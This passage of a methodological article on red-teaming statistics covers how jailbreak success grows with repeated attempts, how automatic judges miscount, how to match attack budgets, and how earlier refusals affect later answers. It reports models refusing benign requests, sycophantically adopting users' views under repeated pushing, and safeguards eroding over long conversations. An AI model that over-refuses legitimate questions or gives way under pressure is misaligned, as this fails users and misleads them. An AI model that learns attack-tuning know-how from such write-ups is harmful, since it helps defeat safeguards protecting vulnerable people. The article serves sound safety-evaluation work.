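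The Beta curve has a bigger problem when some requests can never succeed. Under a Beta distribution, every request has some chance of success, however small, so the forecast always climbs towards 100% as attempts increase. If a filter blocks some requests every time, the true curve levels off below 100%, as in the example where half the requests had p = 0. Feng and colleagues extend the formula to cover this case by multiplying the forecast by 1 − π, where π is the share of requests that can never succeed.

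π is hard to estimate because 100 failures in a row are consistent with p being either zero or one in a thousand. A tester can learn more by inspecting the safeguard. If a classifier always gives the same verdict on the same request, resending that request won't help the user, though rewording it might.

### Where the power law comes from and when it fails

Researchers first found the power law by measurement. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) sent models from 2024 up to 10,000 automatically varied versions of each request. The success rate kept rising with the number of attempts, roughly following a power law, and reached 89% for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

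This was puzzling because the basic formula predicts a much faster decline for any single request. With p = 0.01, the chance that every attempt has failed falls from 37% after 100 attempts to 0.004% after 1,000. A power law falls far more slowly, by the same factor for each tenfold increase in attempts.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues resolved the puzzle in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), using data that included Hughes and colleagues' results on 159 requests. Each request followed the fast curve. The average improved slowly because a few requests had an extremely low chance of success on each attempt, and after many attempts only those had still not succeeded.

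The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is roughly the share with a p below 1/N, because most requests with a p well above 1/N have succeeded by then and most with a p well below it have not. In the example with α = 0.4 and β = 4, 30% of requests have a p below 1 in 100, and 26% are unbroken after 100 attempts. Similarly, 12% have a p below 1 in 1,000, and 11% are unbroken after 1,000 attempts. How fast ASR@N grows at large N therefore depends almost entirely on how many requests have a tiny p, and a small test gives the least information about those requests.

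Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average success rate follows a power law only if the distribution of requests' chances of success also follows one near zero. This explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in Hughes and colleagues' data. Every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, so no very resistant requests slowed the average, and success rose faster than a power law.

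Kazdan and colleagues give several reasons why drawing a straight line through the early part of the curve is a poor way to forecast the rest. The points all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent evidence. Some points are much noisier than others, and the power law may appear only at values of N larger than those tested. In their comparisons, the straight-line method often predicted success rates above 100%. Fitting a Beta distribution to the counts, as SABER also does, came closest to the true values.

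In the later paper *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) questions whether a fixed power law exists. Biroli made 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 400 harmful requests and tried them on two small open models. The power law's exponent, which is SABER's α, rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000, whereas it would stay constant as N grew if the power law were exact. Biroli proposes a distribution of success chances with fewer extremely resistant requests than a Beta distribution has.

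Biroli fitted both methods on 100 attempts and forecast up to 10,000. SABER's Beta forecast of the unbroken share was typically wrong by a factor of 1.7 to 2, and Biroli's by a factor of about 1.2. On one of the models, the two forecasts were equally accurate until fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests were unbroken, and at that point doubling the unbroken share barely changes ASR@N. The difference matters mainly for estimating how many requests will still be unbroken at the end.

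Biroli's result could also explain why SABER's forecasts tend to be too low. If the exponent rises with N, an α fitted at 100 attempts is too small for 1,000. The two sets of experiments differ too much to be sure. Biroli's main tests added random noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which chat service users cannot do. The models had 3 to 7 billion parameters. A check with altered letters gave a similar pattern.

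Even 10,000 attempts did not show which requests are unbreakable. With stricter labelling of the replies, up to 43 of the 400 requests never produced a harmful answer, but their p could be anywhere from zero to about 3 in 10,000. With only 400 requests, the far end of the curve also depends on the single most resistant one, so testers should not draw strong conclusions from its shape there.

### Attempts that learn from refusals

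SABER, Kazdan and colleagues' Beta method and Biroli's model all assume that an attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. Kazdan and colleagues and Biroli both state that their methods don't cover attacks that adapt to earlier replies. But a person who asks again after a refusal has usually learned something from it, and automated attacks can also use earlier refusals to adjust the next attempt.

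The probability p could rise or fall from one attempt to the next. If the user learns from each refusal what to change, p rises and success comes sooner than the formula predicts. If the user tries their best ideas first, or if the rewording drifts away from what they wanted, p falls.

In a recent study, most successes came early. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. In one method, an attacking model read the target's replies and refined its requests over several steps. The first step produced 247 of the 477 successes against Fable 5 (52%) and 364 of the 670 against the later Fable 5.1 (54%). These shares are approximate because Franco's totals after the final check by five judge models differ, at 393 and 685.

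Franco concludes that further refinement gains an attacker little. These counts support that only weakly, because this method stopped every search after three steps and so could not find later successes. A second method allowed up to 12 steps. Its successes against the third model, Opus 4.8, were more spread out but still concentrated in the first two steps, which is better evidence for Franco's conclusion. In both methods, though, each step contained several requests, so a success at the first step may have taken more than one attempt. The search also ended as soon as something worked, which removed the easiest requests before the second step began.

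That removal alone may explain the whole pattern. In the three-step search against Fable 5, 3.2% of the requests succeeded at the first step. Of the 7,579 that remained, another 230 succeeded over the next two steps, or about 1.5% per step. The chance of success fell by about half after the first step, but the requests left by then were more resistant, so the drop doesn't show that the later refinements were worse.

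A Beta distribution with α of about 0.04 and β of about 1.3 reproduces these numbers with independent steps, in which the attacker learns nothing. The early concentration of successes is therefore compatible with a power law, and even typical of one when α is small. It is also compatible with learning that offsets the growing resistance of the remaining requests, and we can't tell which explanation is right from counts of successes per step.

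The same Beta distribution shows why "most successes come early" is weak reassurance. If the distribution held for longer searches, the total success rate would grow from 6% after three steps to about 18% after 100. Each extra step would add very little, but together they would triple the total. Two measured numbers can't establish the shape of a curve, so these figures only illustrate how many successes a three-step limit could miss.

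### Whether the model or the search tool sets the pattern

How early successes come varies with the search tool, even on the same model. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) compared two tools on the same older model, with up to 15 steps each. The share of successes that came after the third step was 11% with one tool and 37% with the other. The 11% is only two successes, so the exact gap is uncertain.

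The share of late successes also depends on the model. With the second tool, it rose to 57% on a model with stronger defences. This would be expected if requests have unequal chances of success, because fewer requests would succeed easily in the first steps on a more resistant model. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had nearly the same share of early successes, but both were also tested with the same three-step limit.

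Some tools are designed to try many starting points without developing any of them far. The default in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) is 30 parallel searches of at most three steps each, so any success must come within three steps. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out more generally that a method with a higher success rate may have better prompts or better rules for when to change direction, or may simply have made more attempts.

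Franco's results also suggest that seeing the model's replies helps an attacker more against some models than others. Against Fable 5, a method that reworded each request once, without seeing any reply, succeeded on 0.42% of requests, while the step-by-step search succeeded on 5.0%. Against Fable 5.1, the success rates were close, at 7.6% and 8.8%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of seeing replies, because part of the search's advantage comes from making more attempts, and Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1.

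An experiment could isolate the effect of seeing earlier refusals by giving the same attacking model the same number of attempts in two conditions, one where it sees those refusals before each new attempt and one where it starts afresh every time. SABER could forecast the second condition's curve of success by number of attempts from a small sample. Any gap between the two conditions' curves would measure the effect of seeing the refusals. The searches would have to run well past three steps to show the whole pattern, and the tester would have to record every attempt within a step separately.

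## Choose the judge, the budget and the baseline

All of these calculations start from a count of successful replies, and a judge decides which replies count. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues showed how much the count depends on the judge. They tried eight methods of getting past refusals on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and scored the replies in three ways. Keyword matching counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier gives each reply a risk score. A model judge, here Qwen3-30B, follows written instructions to rate whether the reply refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is.

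One translation-based method succeeded in 96.0% of 150 cases (144) according to keyword matching, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% (4 cases) according to the model judge. It ranked first of the eight methods by keywords and by the classifier, and last by the model judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such a reply as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it contains nothing dangerous.

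The model judge wasn't always the strictest. It gave another method a success rate of 37%, while the classifier gave that method zero. Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, because the judges may be measuring different things. Keyword matching, for example, measures whether the tested model refused, which is a poor substitute for whether its answer was harmful and useful.

Repeated attempts widen the gap between judges. These are the results for the 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B:

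| Judge | One reply per request | 100 replies per request |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0% | 100% |
| Classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Model judge | 0% | 50% |
| Informal manual inspection | not reported | about 42% |

Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the percentages are no guide to current chatbots, but they do show a measurement problem. The three automatic judges agreed perfectly with one reply per request, and with 100 replies their results differed by up to 50 percentage points. Some of the replies counted as successful were incoherent text containing words from the request. The 42% is also uncertain, because it rests on subjective judgement without written criteria.

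### More attempts need a more accurate judge

A judge makes a false positive when it counts a harmless reply as a success. A few false positives hardly affect a test with one reply per request, but they matter more in a test of ASR@N, where a single one among the N replies is enough to count the whole request as broken.

Suppose a model refuses every time, and the judge wrongly counts 1% of its refusals as successes. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. The second figure would be the model's measured ASR@100, even though the true value is zero. To keep the measured ASR@100 below 5%, the judge could make this mistake on no more than about one refusal in 2,000.

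Real errors probably cluster, because a judge that mislabels one reply is likely to mislabel similar ones. If all the errors fell on a tenth of the requests, at a rate of 10% per reply, the false ASR@100 would be about 10% instead of 63%. The average error rate per reply is the same in both cases, so a tester has to validate the whole procedure, with all N attempts and any step that selects the best reply.

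Judges also miss harmful replies, but repeating the request partly compensates for this. If a judge misses 20% of harmful replies and a request produces three of them, the chance of missing all three is below 1%, provided the misses are independent, which they may not be. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changes such as the style of the reply could raise the share of harmful replies a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. A model that writes all its harmful answers in a style unfamiliar to the judge could therefore look safe however often the tester asks.

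*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the largest check of automatic judges against human labels cited here. People rated 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed with the judge on only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper gives 78% beside that count, but the arithmetic and the paper's description of the ratings both point to 22%.) On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did little better than chance.

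That test is harsh because its sample excludes the plain refusals that any judge would get right. But it resembles a test of many attempts, where the result depends on the few replies that a judge flags. In one comparison, the method that makes many randomly varied attempts had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after it.

The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged replies that were really harmful. This is too severe for a request with many flagged replies, since only one of them has to be harmful for the request to count as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. People still need to read them, because for a request that the model never answers, every extra flagged reply is another false alarm. A panel of judges can't replace human readers, because on some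 requests the judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels.

### Check the judge against people

Human labels are a useful reference only if the raters agree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses about mental health. Their consistency was between 0.09 and 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it was lowest for suicide and self-harm. A judge that matched one of these psychiatrists would often disagree with the other two.

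Better agreement is possible. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on a form with 30 specific items about the chatbot's behaviour. Agreement between clinicians was 0.77, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement between the clinicians' consensus and a model judge using the same form was 0.81, and results were stable across four judge models. The clinicians all worked for one company, Spring Health, and received training and feedback during the study, so another group might agree less.

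Even this judge may not be accurate enough for repeated attempts. The study's preprint, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), compared 1,350 pairs of ratings, each with one from the judge and one from a clinician. In 4.5% of pairs, the judge missed a high potential for harm that the clinician had seen, and in 3.9% it reported one that the clinician had not seen. If 3.9% were its false-positive rate on single replies, and the errors were independent, 20 attempts would produce at least one false success for 55% of harmless requests. The ratings covered aspects of whole conversations, so this figure only illustrates the scale of the problem.

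Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge and human experts agreed on 78 to 87% of counselling dialogues, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.33 to 0.39. When most items belong to one category, a judge can often agree with the experts by nearly always choosing it.

Once testers know a judge's error rates, they can correct for them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this relation:

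reported rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Here a is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It reports 60% for one model and 46% for the other, purely because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. Solving for a gives

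a = (reported rate − f) / (t − f)

For the model reported at 60%, t is 0.9 and f is 0.3, so the corrected rate is 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%. For ASR@N, t and f must apply to the verdict on a request after all N attempts, because rates for single replies would give the wrong correction.

The human-labelled sample adds its own uncertainty, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends confidence intervals that account for uncertainty from both that sample and the main test.

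### Give every method the same number of attempts

A comparison is unfair if one method gets more attempts, even when the judge is accurate. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an earlier study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival, but allowed its own method 392 replies per request and the rival only one. A method with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 replies 98% of the time, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better.

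They also sent Llama 2 7B 160 requests, 50 times each without rewording, and at least one reply passed the judge for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 elaborate methods scored 88% with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, and the repeated requests were run at an unusually high temperature of 2.0. Still, an elaborate method adds little if it barely beats repeating the request. The earlier study had compared its methods only with sending each request once, unchanged, which scored 31%.

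Some of those requests were also harmless, so a high success rate on them isn't evidence of danger. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in one category against the policy those requests were supposed to break, and found only one clear violation.

Testers need a common unit to match budgets. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the target call, which is one reply from the model under test. Refusals, blocked replies and warm-up calls count, and ten replies in one batch count as ten. The paper separately records calls to any model that writes the attempts, because those calls cost money but don't give the chat service a chance to detect the user.

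Which attack method ranks highest can depend on the number of calls allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, a method that searches for better wordings had a 60.5% success rate within five calls to the target model, compared with 43.5% for a method that makes random variations. Within 100 calls, the random method had the higher rate, 96.0% compared with 91.5%. A service that stops users after five attempts would therefore face a different main threat from one that allows 100, so a tester should publish the success rate at every budget up to the limit.

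Part of that reversal may come from the judge. He and colleagues stopped each search at the first reply that an automatic judge flagged, which lets false positives accumulate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that a method of the same kind as the random one fell from first to last after correction. The result shows that rankings depend on the budget, but it does not show that the random method obtained more harmful content.

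Two methods can make the same number of calls but search differently. For example, 25 attempts can be five separate searches of five steps or one search of 25 steps. Nguyen and colleagues compared two methods on the model Vicuna, and the first led by 64% to 32%. When they allowed both methods at most five replies per request, the first trailed by 16% to 66%. The change also cut the first method from five searches to one, so the smaller budget may not be the only cause of the reversal.

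Trying several variants of a method also uses more attempts. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, found that the best variant of one method succeeded on 69% of requests, while the average across nine variants was about 40%. Combining three variants raised the success rate to 88%. They rightly argue that a single figure hides these differences. But the combination used up to three times as many attempts as the best variant alone, and they ran each variant only once. Running the best variant three times would show how much of the extra 19 points comes from variety rather than from the extra attempts.

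The basic baseline is to send the unchanged request as many times as the method is allowed attempts, with the same model settings and judge. A method allowed 20 attempts is compared with 20 unchanged requests. Comparisons between safeguards also need the same number of attempts, model settings and judge.

### What remains when budgets and judges are equal

He and colleagues don't cover methods that build up to a request over several turns of conversation. *MT-JailBench* compares five of these on 159 harmful requests and four models. Each method first ran with its original settings, up to 50 interactions, and its own judge. In a second run, all five had at most ten interactions, with no more than three retries per turn and no restarts. A stricter count accepted a success only if three judges agreed. The results for GPT-5 were:

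| Method | Original budget, own judge | Ten interactions, own judge | Ten interactions, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| B | 81% | 46% | 11% |
| C | 35% | 15% | 11% |
| D | 71% | 65% | 8% |
| E | 57% | 32% | 25% |

Methods B and D had looked strongest. B lost much of its success under the smaller budget, while D kept nearly all of it until the other judges also had to agree. Requiring all three judges to agree under the original budget was enough to put both methods behind C and E, with B at 21% and D at 12%. Matching only the budget would have left D in first place.

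The methods still seem to differ under equal conditions. A and E took the top two places on all four models, although A had been fourth or last on each of them under the original conditions. The gap between the best and worst method shrank on GPT-5 and Llama 3 8B but grew on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. E's lead over A on GPT-5 is about 11 requests out of 159, which could be chance.

The lower percentages come from stricter criteria, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. Requiring three judges to agree removes some real successes along with some false positives, and the judges can share the same mistakes. Banning restarts also disables part of some methods. The final column is a fair comparison for an attacker with ten interactions, but it doesn't reliably estimate what a more patient attacker could achieve.

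### What to report

A reader needs six things to interpret a test of repeated attempts:

1. The definition of success. This could be any reply that isn't a refusal, a breach of policy, or useful dangerous detail. A self-harm test also needs a rule for replies that give both a crisis line and the dangerous detail.
2. N, counted in replies from the model under test, with the number of separate searches and the stopping rule. Failed calls and retries belong in the count.
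3. Whether attempts share a conversation, and whether earlier refusals stay in it.
4. The judge's version, instructions and error rates, checked against people for each model and method. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against reusing one model's error rates for another without justification. When two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can pick the wrong winner.
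5. The number of attempts and successes for each request, including the unchanged baseline. Readers can then see which requests a method added and which would have succeeded anyway.
6. The uncertainty, calculated over requests and not over replies, because 100 replies to one request reveal little about other requests. With 50 requests, an ASR of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36 to 64%, however many replies each request received. Repeating the whole test shows how much the result varies between runs.

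## Test how an earlier refusal changes the next answer

Keeping earlier refusals in the conversation can raise or lower the success rate a test measures. A model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, so once it has refused, the most likely continuation may be another refusal (refusal inertia). Repeated requests may instead make the model more likely to comply, as people sometimes give in to someone who won't stop asking.

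An earlier refusal in a chat can make a model more likely to refuse again, while repeated requests can make it more likely to comply. If the first effect is stronger, a persistent user does better in a new chat, and a test that makes all its attempts in one chat will understate the risk. If the second is stronger, a test that starts a new chat for each attempt will understate it.

### Why refusals come in runs

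Conversations that begin with a refusal rarely lead to an unsafe answer. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 with software that tried to get unsafe replies in five-turn conversations, in seven languages. A model judge found at least one unsafe reply in 54.7% of the conversations. The models refused the opening request in 29% of conversations, and only 6.64% of those produced an unsafe reply later. Singhania and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the refusal remaining in the model's input for the rest of the conversation.

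The comparison is partly unfair by definition. The 54.7% includes conversations in which the very first reply was unsafe, which can't happen when the first reply is a refusal. But this explains little of the gap. The success rate grew by about 80% between the first turn and the fifth, which implies that roughly 30% of conversations had an unsafe first reply. Another 41% or so began with a reply that was neither unsafe nor a refusal. Over half of those turned unsafe later, compared with 7% of the ones that began with a refusal. (The 80% leaves out the two smallest models, so these shares are rough.)

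Differences between the requests are a bigger problem. Suppose that half of all requests are blatant and a model refuses them 95% of the time, while the other half are ambiguous and it refuses them 10% of the time. Suppose also that the model has no memory, so an earlier refusal cannot affect the next reply. The model will still refuse the second attempt at a request 87% of the time if it refused the first, but only 14% of the time if it answered the first. This gap arises because a request that was refused the first time is more likely to be blatant.

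In the 2025 study, the models refused 49% of the opening requests from a public benchmark, which were mostly direct questions, but only 12% of those the team's own testers wrote.

*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026), a study of three small open models, has the same weakness but partly addresses it. The researchers asked the models series of similar questions from two collections of requests that a model should refuse. The models refused about 90% of the time after refusing the previous question, but only 30 to 33% of the time after answering it. When the researchers shuffled the questions so that consecutive ones had little in common, most of the link between one response and the next disappeared. They conclude that the effect depends on a coherent topic. But differences in how blatant the requests are would produce the same result, because after shuffling, a refusal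 no longer indicates how blatant the next question will be.

Simhi and colleagues then used Llama 3.1 8B to compare replies to the same question after a refusal and after an answer. The chance of a refusal differed by 17 percentage points on one collection and 5 on the other, compared with 57 and 59 points in the main test, which averaged all three models. (The paper's table appears to have two rows swapped, but this doesn't affect the differences.) Even the smaller differences aren't due purely to the earlier refusal, because the preceding question also varied. They suggest that refusal inertia exists but is much weaker than the raw pattern implies.

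### Put the refusal in, or take it out

A researcher can avoid the problem of unequal requests by inserting a refusal instead of waiting for one. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which Wei and colleagues added made-up examples of refusals to the model's input and found that attacks succeeded less often. This is causal evidence that refusals in the input can encourage more refusals. But made-up examples may not have the same effect as a model's own refusal of the same request.

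In *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (Cai, September 2026), one copy of the model DeepSeek-Chat tried to persuade another to give false answers to 50 factual questions. It had eight attempts per question, each in a new conversation that contained no earlier refusals. The persuading copy succeeded at least once on 90 to 96% of the questions, depending on how it chose its arguments. Cai concludes that models rely on their earlier refusals to keep resisting persuasion.

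The experiment can't support that conclusion, because no version of it kept the earlier refusals in the conversation for comparison. If each attempt had a 33% chance of success, at least one of eight would succeed 96% of the time, even without inertia. The results do hint that learning from failure added little, since the simplest version, which ignored the earlier replies, succeeded on 48 questions and the most elaborate succeeded on 45. This is weak evidence, because the experiment used only 50 trivia questions and one model.

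### The door-in-the-face experiment

Salespeople and fundraisers sometimes make a large request they expect to be refused, then make the smaller one they wanted all along. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique. In the original 1975 field experiment, it raised agreement to the smaller request from 16.7% to 50%. Jordan tested whether it works on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

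The 60 test items ask for opinions about institutions, not for dangerous content. One asks which advertising agency is the most complacent about problems it has known about for years. The larger version asks the model to rank every agency, call the ranking objectively correct, and say that anyone who disagrees is a fool or brainwashed. Each model received every small request ten times in each of four conditions:

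- on its own, in a new conversation
- after a harmless question on the same topic, which the model normally answered
- after the larger version of the same request, which the model normally declined at least in part
- after the larger version of an unrelated request, which it also normally declined.

Two judge models from other companies read only the final request and reply. A reply counted as an answer only if both judges agreed that the tested model had given its opinion. The table shows the share of small requests that each tested model answered.

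| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the larger version | After an unrelated large request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | 13.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
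| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | 2.0% |

The last column comes from a separate run, in which the rates for direct requests were within about two points of those shown.

Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered similar shares of the direct requests, but after the larger version, Opus 5's share rose by 36.5 percentage points and Gemini's fell by 23. Four Anthropic models answered more often. Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered less often, and the changes for the other two models could be due to chance. A tester therefore can't assume that a result on one company's model will hold for another's.

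Any earlier exchange seems to have been enough to make Gemini withhold its opinion, so its fall may not be due to refusal inertia. The second column shows that Gemini gave its opinion only 0.7% of the time after a harmless question that it had answered. All nine models answered less often after the harmless question than when asked directly, by 17.8 points on average.

The choice of baseline can therefore change the conclusion. Gemini was less willing to answer after the larger version than when asked directly, but no model was less willing after the larger version than after a harmless question in a conversation of the same length. Jordan uses the direct request as the baseline, which is right for measuring what a user gains by asking for too much first. The harmless question is a better baseline for measuring the effect of the refusal itself.

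The topic of the earlier refusal mattered too. Every model answered more often after refusing the larger version of the same request than after refusing an unrelated large request, and the difference was statistically clear for seven of the nine. Asking for less than before seems to help, even on models where the net effect of the earlier refusal is negative.

Opus 5 fully refused the larger version in only 57.5% of trials, and some of its partial answers contained most of the ranking. After a full refusal, it answered the small request 42.3% of the time, compared with at least 97% otherwise. When Jordan counts only full refusals, the gain is still 27 to 34 points, depending on how the trials are weighted.

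### The gain disappears for usable content

Jordan also ran the four conditions on public benchmark requests, using six of the models. Each model received requests that it sometimes refused and sometimes answered. This run excluded the benchmarks' clearly harmful requests, so it doesn't test dangerous content either. But most of the requests that models refused were for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send.

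Here Opus 5 answered 13.3 percentage points less often after a larger version of the request than when asked directly. With only 30 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from −33.3 to +6.7, so the drop could be due to chance. But Opus 5's large gain on opinion questions did not recur, and no other model showed a clear gain.

The same run contains the best evidence of refusal inertia in recent models. For the five models with at least 30 requests each, the share of requests answered fell by 6 to 28 percentage points when a different request that the model tended to refuse came first. Asking a harmless question first changed the share by about 5 points at most, so the length of the conversation alone doesn't explain the drop. The figures for individual models are rough because each model gave only one reply per request and condition. The requests were benign or merely controversial, so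 the extra refusals would often have affected people with legitimate questions.

The request itself affected the answer much more than what came before it. Jordan rewrote 265 requests for usable content so that they asked only for an explanation of the same topic, and the models answered 263 of them every time. These rewrites don't count as successful attempts, because the user doesn't get the content that the model withheld.

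### Whether long conversations weaken safeguards

The main evidence that safeguards wear down is OpenAI's account of its own product, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but may eventually give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages over a long period. It attributed this to parts of the model's safety training degrading as the conversation grows. The admission is credible because it was against the company's interest. But OpenAI gave no failure rate and didn't say how long a conversation has to be before this happens, and it has replaced the models several times since August 2025.

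Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe an audit called SIM-VAIL in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. They simulated users who each had one of five kinds of psychological vulnerability, including depression, psychosis and mania, and one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to endorse a risky decision. They ran every combination three times against each of nine models, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A model judge rated how concerning each reply was, from 1 to 10.

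Concern rose as the conversations went on, fastest for simulated users with mania or psychosis. But some conversations stayed safe, some got worse early or gradually, and others recovered after a bad stretch. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to the minimum for concern throughout.

The rise can't be attributed to conversation length alone. The software playing the user was told to steer the chatbot towards a failure and could adapt to each reply, so its later messages may have been more provocative. It was also told never to ask directly for step-by-step self-harm instructions, so the audit did not test repeated attempts at a refused request. The University of Oxford, in its summary of the work, warns against reading the results as failure rates in ordinary use.

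Weilnhammer and colleagues also ran an experiment that does isolate the effect of an earlier reply. They replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than those in an unedited copy of the same conversation. The difference was only about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, but it lasted for all five turns they followed.

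Refusal inertia and wearing down may therefore have the same cause, which is a model's tendency to repeat its earlier behavior. With this tendency, a safe reply would make the next reply more likely to be safe. But a longer conversation gives the model more chances to produce a first unsafe reply, which would then make further unsafe replies more likely.

*LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) found that continued persuasion after a refusal can overturn it in some frontier models. This finding alone does not show how often that happens with dangerous information, or after how many turns.

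A success rate that rises with every turn is not enough to show whether an earlier refusal changes the next answer. In Singhania and colleagues' conversations, the rate rose every turn, but it counted any unsafe reply so far, so it could not have fallen. The relative increase shrank from 30–40% at the second turn to 5–7% at the fifth. Differences in how easily each request gets an unsafe reply would produce that slowdown even if the model's safeguards never weakened.

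### Whether models give way at once or gradually

Two studies of repeated pressure recorded when models gave in, and their results seem to conflict. The models had to stick to an answer or avoid endorsing the user's view. Neither study involved dangerous requests.

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, asked eight current models 200 questions, ranging from facts and logic puzzles to personal choices. After the first reply, the user pushed a particular answer three times. The model had adopted that answer by the end of 2,453 of 18,631 conversations. It first gave way after the first push in 84.0% of these, after the second in 9.3% and after the third in 6.6%. This means the model gave way at the first push in about 11% of all conversations, and at each later push in between 1 and 1.5% of the remaining ones.

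These figures exclude cases where a model conceded but later reversed its position. Including them raises the overall rate from 13.2% to 16.5%. The higher rate would be the relevant one for dangerous information, since a user who has read the answer can keep it.

In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked the older GPT-4o clinical questions and, when it answered correctly, repeated the same challenge for ten rounds. Across five kinds of challenge, GPT-4o changed its answer at least once in 8 to 23% of trials, with the first change coming on average between rounds 4.5 and 6. Zhu and colleagues conclude that continued pressure can gradually weaken a correct decision.

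The averages look more like repeated draws with a constant chance, as in the basic formula for success within N attempts, than like gradual weakening. If every round had the same small chance of changing the answer, the first changes would be spread almost evenly over the ten rounds, with an average a little above 5. If GPT-4o became more likely to change its answer with each round, the average would be higher. Only one kind of challenge had a clearly higher average, at 5.95, and that figure is based on about 21 changed answers.

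The mix of questions could explain much of the disagreement. In Yang and colleagues' study, the models endorsed the user's view in 77% of conversations about personal choices but gave way in only 1.3% of those about easily checked facts. With such a mix, most of the answers that a push can change do so at the first one, and the rest are firm. Zhu and colleagues used only clinical questions that the model had answered correctly, which are probably more alike. The two studies also used different models, and three pushes are too few to show what happens at the sixth.

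Neither study tests rewording of the request itself. Yang and colleagues varied the argument around the pushed answer but kept the sentence that pushed it identical in every version. They found that the argument hardly mattered. Plain repetition worked in 15.0% of conversations, compared with 12.9% for fallacious arguments and 13.2% for emotional ones.

### A test that separates length, refusal and wording

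A tester can separate these influences by preparing the conversation history in advance and changing one thing at a time. The new request is the same in every condition, apart from a planned rewording. The comparisons would be:

| Influence | Condition | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 20 harmless exchanges on the topic | 1 harmless exchange on the topic |
| A refusal of the same request | 1 refusal of that request | 1 harmless exchange on the topic |
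| A refusal of something else | 1 refusal of a different request | 1 harmless exchange on a different topic |
| Repeated pressure | 20 refusals of the same request | 20 harmless exchanges on the topic |
| Wording | The request in new words | The request in its original words, after the same history |

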